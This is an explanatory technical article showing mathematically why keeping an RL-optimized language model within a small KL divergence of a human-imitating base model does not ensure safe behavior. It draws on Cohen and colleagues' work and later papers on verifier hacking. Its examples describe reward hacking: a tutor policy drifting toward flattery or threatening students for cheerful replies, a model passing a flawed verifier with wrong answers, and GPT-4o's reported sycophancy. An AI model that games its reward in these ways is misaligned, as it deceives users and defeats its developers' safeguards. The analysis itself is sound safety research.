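# Why a Small KL Divergence from a Model of Human Behavior Does Not Guarantee Safe Behavior

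## Keeping an optimized policy close to a model of human behavior

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring what it does and adjusting it to raise the scores. Developers of large language models apply it after training the model to predict text, much of it written by people. The scores never measure exactly what the developers want, so a system that RL has pushed far enough toward high scores may do strange or harmful things that score well. A common restraint is KL regularization, which penalizes or caps the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure from information theory of how far the system's behavior has moved from that of the predictive model. Developers hope that a system that stays close to a model of human behavior won't do what no human would do.

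### The teacher in the chat

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every action available in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of one), though it is often easier to treat a whole reply as a single action. A reward is a number that the training process assigns to the system's behavior.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) sets up a simple case in which an assistant writes the teacher's lines in a chat and a language model writes the student's. A sentiment classifier rates how positive each of the student's replies sounds, from 0 to 1, and that score is the assistant's reward.

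The designers of a teaching assistant presumably want students to learn something and be treated decently. That goal is their true utility. The sentiment score, which rewards cheerful replies, is only a proxy reward, and the difference between it and the true utility is the reward error. In ordinary lessons the two probably rise and fall together, since good teaching tends to please students, but they diverge when the assistant praises students excessively. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a real case of excessive praise. After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o told a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet" that the claim was "incredibly powerful". Human raters can teach a model to respond this way if they favor supportive answers over accurate ones.

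The trusted policy, τ, is the way human teachers choose their lines. Cohen and colleagues assume only that these teachers avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue, but the teachers may be mediocre in every other respect. No one can write τ down, so developers use transcripts to train the base policy, β, which predicts what a human teacher would write next. Many papers call β the reference policy. RL then produces the optimized policy, π, usually by changing a copy of β to earn more reward.

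### Measuring the distance

For any action x, the ratio π(x)/β(x) is the factor by which optimization has multiplied its probability. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio, taken over the actions that π chooses:

KL(π‖β) = Σₓ π(x) · log( π(x)/β(x) )

Suppose the student has just made a mistake, and the teacher can either correct it or skip it and praise the student to the skies. The base policy corrects with probability 0.99 and praises with probability 0.01. After training, π does each half the time. Then

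KL(π‖β) = 0.5·ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614

This distance is in nats because it is calculated with the natural logarithm. Base-2 logarithms would give it in bits, and since a nat is about 1.44 bits, the same distance is 2.33 bits.

Cohen and colleagues interpret KL(π‖β) by considering an observer who sees the teacher's choices and wonders whether π or β made them. If π did, KL(π‖β) is the amount of evidence for π that the observer should expect to get. In the example, one choice multiplies the odds in favor of π by a geometric average of about five.

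The order of the two policies matters. KL(β‖π), which averages over what the base policy does, is only 0.64 nats for the same pair. If β gives an action zero probability and π gives it any positive probability, KL(π‖β) is infinite. Much of the method's appeal as a safety measure comes from this property, because any action that is impossible under the base policy stays impossible under every policy at a finite KL from it. The method also discourages actions that are merely unlikely under the base policy, though less strongly, because the logarithm in KL(π‖β) grows as β(x) shrinks.

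The divergence over a whole conversation is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, given what came before. Cohen and colleagues also take the maximum over everything the student might say, so that their limit holds whatever π observes. Even a small average of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 200 tokens, and π need not spread them evenly. It can diverge sharply in one line and follow β almost exactly afterwards. For this reason, they advise practitioners to consider the total for an episode rather than the figure per token.

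### Penalties, budgets and the tilted policy

Developers can build the distance into training in two ways. In the penalty form they maximize

E_π[r(x)] − λ·KL(π‖β),

where r is the proxy reward and the coefficient λ sets the price of a nat. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the second term: a policy that maximizes a learned reward alone may exploit the errors in it. In typical code the reward arrives once, at the end of the reply, while the penalty falls on each token as the difference between the two policies' log-probabilities. In the budget form the developers maximize E_π[r(x)] subject to KL(π‖β) ≤ B, with B a fixed number of nats for the episode or for the system's whole lifetime.

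The penalized problem has an exact solution:

π*(x) = β(x)·exp(r(x)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σₓ β(x)·exp(r(x)/λ)

In words, take the base policy, multiply each probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, and rescale so that everything sums to one. Each additional λ of reward multiplies an action's relative probability by e. The proof takes one line of algebra, which appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) among other places. Substituting the definition of π* turns the penalized objective into

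λ·log Z − λ·KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. This assumes that Z is finite, which can fail when the reward has heavy tails, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

In the chat example, suppose praise earns a reward of 0.9 and correction earns 0.4. The base policy's odds are 99 to 1 against praise. Setting λ to about 0.109 multiplies the odds of praise by exp(0.5/0.109), or roughly 99, which gives the same even split as before. Halving λ squares that factor, so π praises 99 times in 100, at a KL divergence of 4.50 nats.

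The same arithmetic shows how a penalty differs from a budget. At these rewards, a λ of 0.109 and a budget of 1.61 nats select the same policy, the even split. If the gap between the two rewards were 1 instead of 0.5, the policy under the same λ would praise 99 times in 100, while the budget would still hold it to the even split. A penalty sets no limit on the KL, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any finite KL. Cohen and colleagues encountered this problem in an experiment. Once their agent found a strategy with a high reward, the fixed penalty per token became too small to matter, and when they raised the penalty enough to restrain the agent, it never learned anything. They switched to a network architecture that keeps the episode's KL within a set budget.

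The formula describes the best policy for the penalized objective, but actual training may stop well short of it. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) constructed a case in which the base policy produces the best response at least one time in six. Plain gradient ascent, with or without a KL penalty toward the base policy, first drives the probability of that response to nearly zero and then needs exponentially many steps to bring it back. A safety argument should still hold at the optimum, because better training methods come closer to it.

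### Which training recipes still use it

KL regularization is no longer universal in the RL training of cutting-edge language models. In 2024 Cohen and colleagues wrote that all such models were RL agents with KL regularization to a purely predictive base policy. According to Lambert, most implementations of RL from human feedback, where the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences, still had a KL term as of 2026. Many developers of reasoning models removed it because their runs are longer and their rewards (often an automatic check of the answer) are harder to exploit. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, calls the removal common practice and reports no over-optimization or instability from it. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the term because the reference model didn't fit in the memory of the two GPUs used for training. Five training runs on Nvidia's Nemotron model in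 *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) had no KL term either. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept the term but varied its strength by domain, and for mathematics a weak penalty or none could work better.

Where developers still use a KL term, its reference may not be a model of human behavior. The final model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) learns by minimizing its KL to more than ten expert models that RL has already optimized. Nvidia's recipe in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) has a similar stage, where 5 to 10 percent of the prompts use a frozen copy of the model's starting checkpoint as the reference, and that checkpoint had also been through RL. Huang and colleagues recommend repeatedly resetting the reference to the latest policy, in which case a small KL at each reset puts no fixed limit on the total drift from the original. Even the most common reference, a model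 fine-tuned to follow instructions, may have learned largely from other models' output. Lambert describes the instruction data for the open model Tülu 3 as primarily synthetic. The argument below therefore fits fewer systems than it did in 2024, and it fits best where developers keep π close to one frozen model that predicts human behavior.

### The safety argument

Let X be something a human teacher would almost never do, such as threatening a student until the student writes something cheerful. The case for KL regularization as a safeguard then runs:

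1. Humans would almost never do X.
2. The base policy predicts humans well.
3. The optimized policy is within a small KL divergence of the base policy.
4. Therefore the optimized policy almost never does X.

Each premise can be true on a reasonable reading while the conclusion is false. One gap is that the KL budget in premise 3 limits an average of log-ratios over everything π does, while the conclusion is about the probability of X, a single rare event. Cohen and colleagues treat this step as fairly safe, arguing that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the base policy stay very unlikely. How far that holds depends on the size of the budget. A budget of 1.61 nats is enough to raise an action's probability from 1% to 50%, and their experiments used budgets of 10 and 20 nats per episode.

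The other gap is between the model and the humans. A predictive model trained on transcripts does well when KL(τ‖β) is small, but that divergence is an average over what humans do, so it barely penalizes the model for giving a small probability to things humans never do. Suppose that human teachers never threaten anyone, and that β gives a threat a probability of one in a thousand but otherwise matches them. Then KL(τ‖β) is about 0.001 nats, which is excellent for a predictor. If π equals β, KL(π‖β) is exactly zero, but KL(π‖τ) is infinite because π sometimes makes threats and τ never does. Cohen and colleagues state the general fact as a proposition. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so small values of KL(τ‖β) and KL(π‖β) guarantee nothing about KL(π‖τ). They also prove a stronger result, that when the base policy is an ideal Bayesian imitator, a modest KL budget can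 allow nearly reward-maximizing behavior that no demonstrator would ever show.

One in a thousand might be tolerable if it stayed there. Whether it does depends on the third source of trouble, the reward error, which determines which of β's improbable actions training makes more probable. Write the proxy reward as true utility plus error, r = U + e. The tilting factor then splits in two:

exp(r/λ) = exp(U/λ)·exp(e/λ)

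An error of 0.5 in an action's favor therefore multiplies its relative probability as much as a real benefit of 0.5 would. If frightened students write cheerful replies, the classifier gives threats a high score, and training raises their small probability under β. If frightened students write unhappy replies, training pushes the probability of threats below one in a thousand and uses the same KL budget to raise the probability of some other behavior that the classifier overrates, such as praise for a wrong answer.

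## What a KL limit says about the probability of a rare event

Suppose for now that the base policy imitates the teachers perfectly, so β = τ. The safety argument can then fail only in the step from a small KL divergence to a small probability of the threat, X. Let q be the probability that the base policy makes a threat at some point in a conversation, and let p be the probability that the optimized policy does. How large can p be for a given q and KL budget?

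### From a budget to a probability

The answer comes from the data-processing inequality, which holds that no way of processing an observation makes two distributions easier to tell apart. Imagine discarding the whole transcript except for a note of whether it contained a threat. The note reads "yes" with probability p under π and q under β, and the divergence between the two kinds of note can't exceed the divergence between the full transcripts:

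p·ln(p/q) + (1−p)·ln((1−p)/(1−q)) ≤ KL(π‖β)

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, get from here to a usable bound in two lines. Split each logarithm on the left. The terms p·ln p + (1−p)·ln(1−p) never add up to less than −ln 2, the value they take at p = ½. The term (1−p)·ln(1/(1−q)) is never negative, so dropping it only makes the left side smaller. What remains is p·ln(1/q) − ln 2 ≤ KL(π‖β), or

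p ≤ (KL(π‖β) + ln 2) / ln(1/q)

This bound depends directly on the budget but only logarithmically on the rarity of the event. For a one-in-a-billion event, ln(1/q) is just 20.7. The table shows how likely such an event can be under various budgets. The middle column gives the exact solution to the first inequality, and the right-hand column gives the simpler bound.

| KL budget (nats) | Largest possible p when q = 10⁻⁹ | Simple bound |
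|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0008 | 0.034 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 0.516 | 0.516 |
| 20 | 0.971 | 0.999 |

With a KL budget of 10 nats, a policy can make a threat in more than half of its conversations even if the base policy does so in only one in a billion. The simple bound is loose for small budgets, but even with 0.01 nats, the exact maximum probability is about 800,000 times the base probability.

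A policy can reach each figure in the middle column by changing only how often threats occur, while keeping β's relative probabilities among conversations with a threat and among those without. The yes-or-no note then captures the whole difference between that policy and β, so the inequality becomes an equality. The tilted policy described earlier does this if the reward is 1 for a conversation with a threat and 0 for any other. It multiplies the odds of a threat by exp(1/λ), so a λ of 0.048 raises the probability of a threat from one in a billion to an even chance, with a KL divergence from β of 9.7 nats.

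Raising p to 1 gives the base policy conditioned on X. Every conversation with a threat becomes 1/q times as probable as before, so the log-ratio is the same for all of them and the divergence is exactly ln(1/q). An appendix to *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011), a database paper about storing the uncertain output of text-recognition software, contains a short proof that no other distribution confined to X is closer to the original. If the base policy makes a threat in one of every billion conversations, making a threat certain requires a divergence of 20.7 nats. A limit of 10 nats allows a policy to do with certainty anything that the base policy does at least once in 22,026 conversations, and a limit of 20 nats allows anything it does at least once in 485 million.

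Making the event rarer under β helps little. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that under a fixed KL limit, the highest probability a rare action can reach shrinks only as 1/log(1/q), whereas under a fixed limit on the χ² divergence it shrinks as √q. If threats were a billion times rarer, at q = 10⁻¹⁸, a KL limit of 10 nats would still allow them in about a quarter of conversations. Keeping them below 1 percent under the same limit would require a q of about 10⁻⁴³⁷.

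This is because KL is an average over what π does. The large log-ratio ln(p/q) counts only in the conversations where the policy makes the threat, so the KL is roughly p ln(p/q). The logarithm grows slowly as q shrinks, and p is at most 1.

These figures are worst cases. Optimization would not favor threats if a more common behavior earned the same reward with a smaller KL divergence. But which rare events become more likely depends on the reward, and the KL limit applies in the same way whether or not those events are harmful.

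### What closeness does secure

The guarantee that impossible actions stay impossible rarely applies to language models. They normally compute token probabilities with a softmax, whose outputs are all positive, so no text is impossible unless the developers block it by other means.

When q is merely small, a KL limit much lower than those above keeps p small. Raising an event's probability from q to a small p requires a KL divergence of at least about p·(ln(p/q) − 1) nats. Keeping a one-in-a-billion threat below one in a million therefore requires a limit of about 0.000006 nats per conversation. That limit also has to cover everything else the policy learns, so it allows almost no training. If the policy used all of it on a fifty-fifty choice between two good explanations, the probabilities would shift only to about 50.17% and 49.83%.

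Cohen and colleagues' view that very bad outcomes stay very unlikely under a KL limit is therefore true for budgets this small or for astronomically rare outcomes. It isn't true in general for a one-in-a-billion outcome under the budgets of 10 or 20 nats in their experiments.

A recent analysis of flawed automatic graders arrives at a similar limit from another direction. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study RL with verifiable rewards, where a program called a verifier awards 1 to a response that passes its check and 0 to one that fails. A hack, in their terms, is a wrong response that passes. They consider training that maximizes the pass rate minus λ times the KL from a fixed reference policy, and they idealize it as exact gradient ascent in infinitely small steps. The penalized objective then never falls, so each nat of divergence must bring in at least λ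 of extra pass rate. Since the pass rate can't exceed 1, a policy that starts at the reference with pass rate p₀ never gets further away than

KL(π‖β) ≤ (1 − p₀)/λ

So when the reward has an upper bound, a KL penalty also implies a limit on the KL divergence. Moya and colleagues then apply Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that the probability of any event, including a hack, can differ between the two policies by at most √(KL/2).

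This guarantee is weak with realistic numbers. If the reference passes 30 percent of the time and λ is 0.05, the KL may reach 14 nats, but Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit above 2 nats, where its bound on the change in probability reaches 1. Using it to guarantee that hacks rise by no more than ten percentage points requires a KL under 0.02 nats, and therefore a λ of 35. At that setting, the best penalized policy passes 30.6 percent of the time instead of 30. The bound is loose partly because Pinsker's inequality doesn't account for how rare the event was under the reference. A KL of 0.02 nats can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to only about 0.15 percent.

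Moya and colleagues stress a different limitation, which is that their bound restricts how much the policy changes but not in which direction. The penalty depends on the policy and the reference, neither of which contains information about which passing responses are correct. Swapping the labels "correct" and "hack" among the passing responses would therefore not change training. An update that reduces hacks under one labeling reduces correct answers under the other, so a KL penalty can't guarantee fewer hacks without a loss of correct answers. Moya and colleagues get around this with audits that reveal whether some of the passing responses are correct.

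The bound also does not imply that hacks are rare unless they were already rare under the reference model. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that had those two right and the rest wrong. Before RL, they fine-tuned the model on demonstrations, 30 percent of which were hacks. After ordinary RL, the model passed the check on 99.4 percent of test prompts but was correct on only 2.2 percent, so it hacked about 97 percent of them. If the model began RL hacking at the same rate as its demonstrations, that rise requires a KL divergence of only about one nat.

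### Tokens, prompts and whole deployments

Everything so far concerns the divergence over a whole conversation, which the chain rule builds up from the divergences at single tokens. The rule holds because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the log-ratios add up. In symbols,

KL(π‖β) = Σₜ E_π[ KL( π(·|x₍<t₎) ‖ β(·|x₍<t₎) ) ]

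where x₍<t₎ is the text before token t. *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* (2024) contains a proof for language models. Each opening stretch of text counts in proportion to the probability that π writes it.

The bound on p uses the total on the left, not the average per token. If a policy's opening words contribute 10 nats to the total and it copies β from then on, its average is 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens and 0.001 over 10,000. But the opening words are just as likely to be a threat in the longer conversation.

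Cohen and colleagues point out that, by the chain rule, the KL divergence over a lifetime is the sum of the divergence up to any chosen moment and the expected divergence afterwards. A policy that has imitated β exactly for a year can therefore still diverge from it by the full limit. Its good record is no evidence that it will go on imitating β, unless the limit on the remaining divergence is small too.

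Averaging over prompts can hide a large divergence, just as averaging over tokens can. For models that respond to prompts, *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) describes reporting the average KL divergence over a collection of prompts. Suppose one prompt in a thousand has a divergence of 10 nats and the rest have none. The reported average is 0.01 nats, yet on that one prompt, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance under the model of human behavior may be more likely than not under the other model. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the maximum over possible observations, but nobody can compute that maximum by sampling ordinary prompts.

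The risk and the divergence also add up across conversations. The limit of 0.000006 nats from above lets the probability of a threat rise from one in a billion to one in a million per conversation. Over a million independent conversations, the chance of at least one threat rises from 0.1 percent to 63 percent, and the total divergence is about 6 nats. For harms that matter even if they happen once, the relevant limit is the one for the system's whole period of use. This is presumably why Cohen and colleagues state their theory for a lifetime limit.

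### Which way the divergence runs

If the base policy is imperfect, KL(π‖τ) must be small to apply the bound to the human teachers, with q as how often they make threats. Training the base policy reduces a different quantity, KL(τ‖β). The usual objective is the average of −ln β(x) over what the humans wrote, which equals the entropy of the human choices plus KL(τ‖β). The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so better prediction means a smaller KL(τ‖β).

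A line of algebra shows what is missing:

KL(π‖τ) = KL(π‖β) + E_π[ ln(β(x)/τ(x)) ]

The KL limit controls the first term on the right. The second measures how much more probability the base policy gives to π's actions than humans do. Training doesn't control this term, because the training objective averages over human choices rather than over π's actions.

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, by which two points that are both near a third must be near each other. The proof by Cohen and colleagues that KL divergence doesn't obey it uses a coin, and it generalizes the earlier example of the one-in-a-thousand threat. For any ε greater than zero, let the trusted policy τ always choose tails, and let π and β both choose heads with probability ε/2 (or ½ if ε is more than 1). Then:

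- KL(π‖β) = 0, because the two policies are identical.
- KL(τ‖β) = ln(1/(1 − ε/2)), which is less than ε. For ε = 0.01 it is about 0.005 nats.
- KL(π‖τ) = ∞, because π sometimes chooses heads and τ never does.

The gap opens however small ε is, and without any reward or optimization.

If no probability ratio is extreme, a bound on the KL divergence in one direction also bounds it in the other, but only weakly. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) proves that one direction is at most max(4R, 1)·e^(8R+1)/R² times the other, assuming that neither policy makes any response more than e^(4R) times as probable as the other policy does. For R = 1, which keeps the ratios below 55, this multiple exceeds 32,000. The assumption also excludes the case that matters most here, in which an action has zero probability under τ and positive probability under β.

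The direction of the divergence also matters for the limit on π. Some RL algorithms, such as Trust Region Policy Optimization, instead limit the average of KL(old policy‖new policy). As Russo explains, this penalizes a policy for dropping actions that it used to take. It would give almost no protection against new behavior. Under a limit of B nats on KL(β‖π), a policy can raise the probability of an extremely rare event to about 1 − e^(−B), no matter how rare the event was. A limit of one nat allows a probability of about 63 percent, even for an event that is impossible under the base policy. Developers who penalize KL(π‖β) have therefore chosen the safer direction.

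### Why limiting total variation is worse

Because a KL limit constrains rare events so weakly, one might prefer a measure based directly on differences in probability. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If this distance is at most 0.1, no event can be more than ten percentage points more likely under one policy than under the other, which seems to be the kind of guarantee that a KL limit doesn't provide.

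Cohen and colleagues prove that such a limit works badly even when the base policy β is a perfect copy of the trusted one. They consider the policy that earns the most expected reward within a given total variation distance of β. They show that if this policy makes any action more probable than β does, no other available action leads to a higher expected total reward.

The proof uses an exchange argument. If the policy has made a suboptimal action more likely than it is under β, we can move a small amount of probability from a course of events that begins with that action to one that begins with a better action and continues optimally. Removing the probability brings the policy closer to β by that amount, and adding it elsewhere moves the policy away by at most the same amount. The change therefore increases the expected reward without increasing the distance from β, so the original policy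 can't have been the best one within the limit.

All the probability that the policy moves therefore goes to reward-maximizing actions. In the settings that concern Cohen and colleagues, maximizing the reward causes the damage, so the outcome is about as bad as the limit allows. This holds even for actions humans rarely take, because moving a tenth of the probability onto an action adds about 0.1 to the total variation distance whether humans take that action often, once in a billion times or never. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) similarly notes that two policies can be within ε of each other in total variation while one has an infinite KL from the reference, because it puts probability ε on a response that the reference never gives. Theorists often avoid this problem by assuming bounded densities.

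Suppose the base policy for a teacher corrects a mistake plainly 70 percent of the time, for a reward of 0.4, and with some encouragement 30 percent of the time, for a reward of 0.6. Once in a billion times it threatens the student, for which the misguided classifier gives a reward of 0.9. Under a total variation limit of 0.1, the best policy moves ten percentage points from plain correction to threats. Under a KL penalty with λ = 0.1, the best policy gives encouragement 76 percent of the time and makes threats about five times in 100 million, at a divergence of 0.45 nats. The KL penalty steers the policy toward reward it can get by doing more of what teachers already do.

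That preference holds only if the penalty is strong enough. When λ falls to 0.0154, the best policy makes threats about half the time, with a KL divergence of about 10.3 nats.

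## Why a Bayesian imitator gives weight to actions no human has taken

A finite set of transcripts can't show which actions human teachers would never take. A careful predictor trained on them therefore assigns some probability to actions that no one in the transcripts took, including many that no one ever would. A base policy that copied the teachers perfectly would be exactly as likely to make a threat as they are, but no one can train such a policy from transcripts.

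### Counting what has never happened

Suppose that a million recorded teaching turns contain no threats. The obvious estimate for the next turn is zero, but a predictor that uses zero has an infinite log loss if a threat then occurs. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed an alternative in the eighteenth century. If something has happened s times in n trials, take its probability on the next trial to be

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

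The rule comes from treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible beforehand, then averaging the rates, weighted by how well each fits the record. After a million turns without a threat, it gives a threat on the next turn a probability of 1 in 1,000,002. A policy that is certain to make that threat has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the predictor. A limit of 10 nats would still allow the threat about 76 percent of the time. Each doubling of the record adds only 0.69 nats to the 13.8, so reaching 20 nats takes about 485 million turns without a threat.

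Laplace's rule can't apply separately to every unseen action, since a million of them at one in a million each would add up to a probability of 1. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, instead gives the total probability that the next observation is of a new kind. The estimate is N₁/N, where N is the number of observations so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If 2,000 kinds of teaching move appear only once in a million turns, about one turn in 500 should contain a new kind.

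A predictor that gave unseen moves no probability would therefore be wrong about once in 500 turns. An accurate predictor has to spread 0.2 percent of its probability over moves that aren't in the record, and the record doesn't show which of those moves a teacher might make. The estimate also assumes that future turns come from the same source as past ones, so it doesn't apply to situations that the source has never produced.

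### Hypotheses about the demonstrator

Laplace's rule is a small case of Bayesian prediction, in which the hypotheses are constant rates. Cohen and colleagues use a much more general version. In theirs, a hypothesis ν is a complete rule for predicting what comes next: given any history x₍<t₎ of actions and observations, it assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. The hypothesis class M is a countable set of such rules, and the prior gives each of them a positive weight w(ν), with the weights summing to one. The posterior weight after a history is

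w(ν|x₍<t₎) = w(ν)·ν(x₍<t₎) / Σ_ν′ w(ν′)·ν′(x₍<t₎)

where ν(x₍<t₎) is the probability that ν assigns to the whole history, and the sum runs over every hypothesis ν′ in the class. The Bayesian mixture ξ averages all the predictions using these weights:

ξ(x|x₍<t₎) = Σ_ν w(ν|x₍<t₎)·ν(x|x₍<t₎)

When trusted humans chose the actions at the start of the history, ξ is a Bayesian imitator of the trusted policy. Its prediction combines every hypothesis that the history hasn't ruled out, each in proportion to its weight.

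The hypotheses can allow turns to depend on each other and the future to differ from the past. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) sets out the theory without assuming independence or that the future resembles the past. This generality lets ξ learn that teachers behave differently on exam days, but it also allows hypotheses under which teachers will behave very strangely tomorrow.

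### Why new situations are worse

An event is unprecedented if we can describe it but it hasn't yet happened in the history. One example, which we'll call E, is the arrival of the year 2030. Under the ordinary hypothesis about a teacher, the teacher stays silent on any given turn with a probability of one in a million and otherwise replies as teachers do. The switch hypothesis is identical until E, after which the teacher always stays silent. We assign the switch hypothesis a prior weight of 10⁻⁶ and the ordinary one the rest.

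Both hypotheses assign the same probability to every transcript from before 2030, so those probabilities cancel in the posterior odds. The odds stay at a million to one whether the imitator trains on a hundred transcripts or a hundred billion. In a larger class of hypotheses, the data would rule out others and the weights of these two would grow, but their ratio wouldn't change. Only a human's behavior after E could change that ratio, and by then the optimized policy may be choosing the actions.

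The table shows the KL divergence of a policy that stays silent for a thousand turns after E from each of three base policies. Under each base policy, the probability of silence on the first turn is one or two in a million.

| Base policy | Cost of 1,000 silent turns (nats) |
|---|---|
| Independent one-in-a-million chance each turn | 13,816 |
| Laplace's rule, after a million turns without silence | 7,904 |
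| Mixture of the two hypotheses | 13.8 |

In the mixture, nearly all of the KL divergence comes from the first turn. Each hypothesis contributes about one in a million to the probability of silence, so the first silence adds 13.1 nats. It also makes the two hypotheses equally likely, because the ordinary one gave that silence a probability a million times lower than the switch hypothesis did. The second silence therefore adds only 0.69 nats. After that, the switch hypothesis has almost all the weight, so the third silence adds about a millionth of a nat and the remaining 997 add practically nothing.

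Laplace's rule adapts much more slowly, because one silent turn in a million barely changes the estimated rate. The mixture adapts at once because one of its hypotheses already contains the whole pattern of behavior. A budget of 20 nats therefore allows the thousand silent turns, or even a million, but it would allow only one if silent turns were independent of each other.

### Where the prior weights come from

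The weight of 10⁻⁶ was an assumption. The Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, derives weights from the length of computer programs. Take every program that reads a history, along with a supply of random coin flips, and prints a next symbol. Each one defines a hypothesis, and a program of ℓ bits has a prior weight of

w = 2^(−ℓ)

The programming language must be prefix-free, meaning that no complete program is the beginning of another, so that the total weight doesn't exceed one. Bayesian prediction with this class and prior is Solomonoff induction. Equivalently, as Cohen and colleagues describe, the probability ξ assigns to a text is the probability that a universal computer running random bits prints output that starts with that text.

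The description length K(x), also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies x. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so if adding the switch takes 20 extra bits, the switch hypothesis has about a millionth (2⁻²⁰) of the ordinary hypothesis's weight. The teacher's ordinary behavior may take a billion bits to describe, but both programs contain that description, so its length doesn't affect the ratio.

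Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, calculate such a prior for 177,591 rules that generate sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The rule "output 1 forever" takes 3.58 bits to describe and has about 10 percent of the total weight. A rule that derives each digit from the previous two takes 20.43 bits and has less than a millionth of the weight. The three rules that repeat a single digit together have about twice the weight of all 177,147 rules that derive each digit from the previous two.

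Permanent silence is the teacher's version of "output 1 for ever". Teachers might instead start to behave like one particular schoolmaster after 2030. That would be far more human, but the program for it would be longer because it has to specify the schoolmaster. The prior depends only on a program's length, not on whether a person would behave that way. Continuing as before needs no extra bits, so it keeps most of the weight, and the simplest departures from it get most of the rest.

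The number of bits needed to specify a departure from human behavior depends on the programming language. A limit of 20 nats allows 29 bits, which is less than four characters of ordinary computer text, so in a typical language even "if the year is 2030 or later, print nothing" would be too long. Other languages can express the same instruction in fewer bits. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that the relevant length is relative to the information a learner already has. Someone who has memorized *Hamlet* needs only a few words to specify the entire play. Similarly, a predictor with access to much of the internet could specify a film villain's way of talking very briefly. With that background knowledge, some elaborate inhuman behavior would also have a short description.

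### The guarantee that the imitator does have

Bayesian imitation is nonetheless an excellent way to predict humans. If the trusted policy τ is in the hypothesis class, the sum that defines ξ includes τ's own term, and no other term is negative. For any sequence x, therefore,

ξ(x) ≥ w(τ)·τ(x), and so ln( τ(x)/ξ(x) ) ≤ ln( 1/w(τ) )

As Ebtekar and colleagues point out, this holds even if an adversary picks the sequence. Averaging over what τ actually does, and splitting the total into steps with the chain rule, gives

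Σₜ E_τ[ KL( τ(·|x₍<t₎) ‖ ξ(·|x₍<t₎) ) ] ≤ ln( 1/w(τ) )

The limit applies to the whole future, however long. Under the Solomonoff prior it is K(τ)·ln 2 nats. If the shortest program for the teachers is a billion bits long, the total can't exceed 693 million nats, or an average of about 0.0007 nats per token over a trillion tokens. For a source with no randomness, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a similar bound on the total probability the imitator ever assigns to wrong next symbols.

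KL(τ‖ξ) averages over human behavior. If the teachers keep teaching after 2030, giving a one-in-a-million probability to permanent silence therefore raises the imitator's KL divergence by only about a millionth of a nat.

The derivation also never used the fact that τ is the true source. It works equally well for every other policy in the class:

KL(π‖ξ) ≤ ln( 1/w(π) )

The same bound holds for future behavior after a given history, with the posterior weight replacing the prior weight. So the inequality that makes ξ good at predicting humans also places ξ within 13.8 nats of the teacher who falls silent in 2030. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem applies this to a reward-seeking program.

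### Three reasons for a small probability

A base policy might give silence a probability of one in a million because teachers really are silent that often. More or better training won't remove this probability, and neither would regularizing to the humans themselves. The Good–Turing method estimates the total probability of the kinds of human behavior that aren't yet in the record.

The figure may instead reflect uncertainty about the teachers. Perhaps they would never stay silent after E, but the data doesn't rule out silence, so ξ correctly assigns it some probability. Observing teachers after E would resolve this uncertainty, but more transcripts from before E would not.

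The model may also fit badly, because real training only approximates ξ. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that even a small approximation error allows very poor predictions in rare circumstances. Suppose a trained predictor ρ has an expected log loss within η bits of the ideal, so that KL(ξ‖ρ) ≤ η. If an opening stretch of text has probability q under ξ, then in a two-symbol alphabet, replacing one of ξ's predictions after that opening with a coin flip adds at most q bits to the expected loss. A total allowance of η bits therefore permits at least η/q replacements. If q is one in a billion and η is 0.001 bits for the entire sequence, the predictor can guess at random a million times in a row after that opening.

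Li and Teng also prove that the additional prediction error, averaged over sources according to the prior, is only of order η. A predictor can therefore perform well on average and still behave arbitrarily after a rare opening. Its errors there can give inhuman actions far more probability than the ideal imitator would, or ordinary human actions far less.

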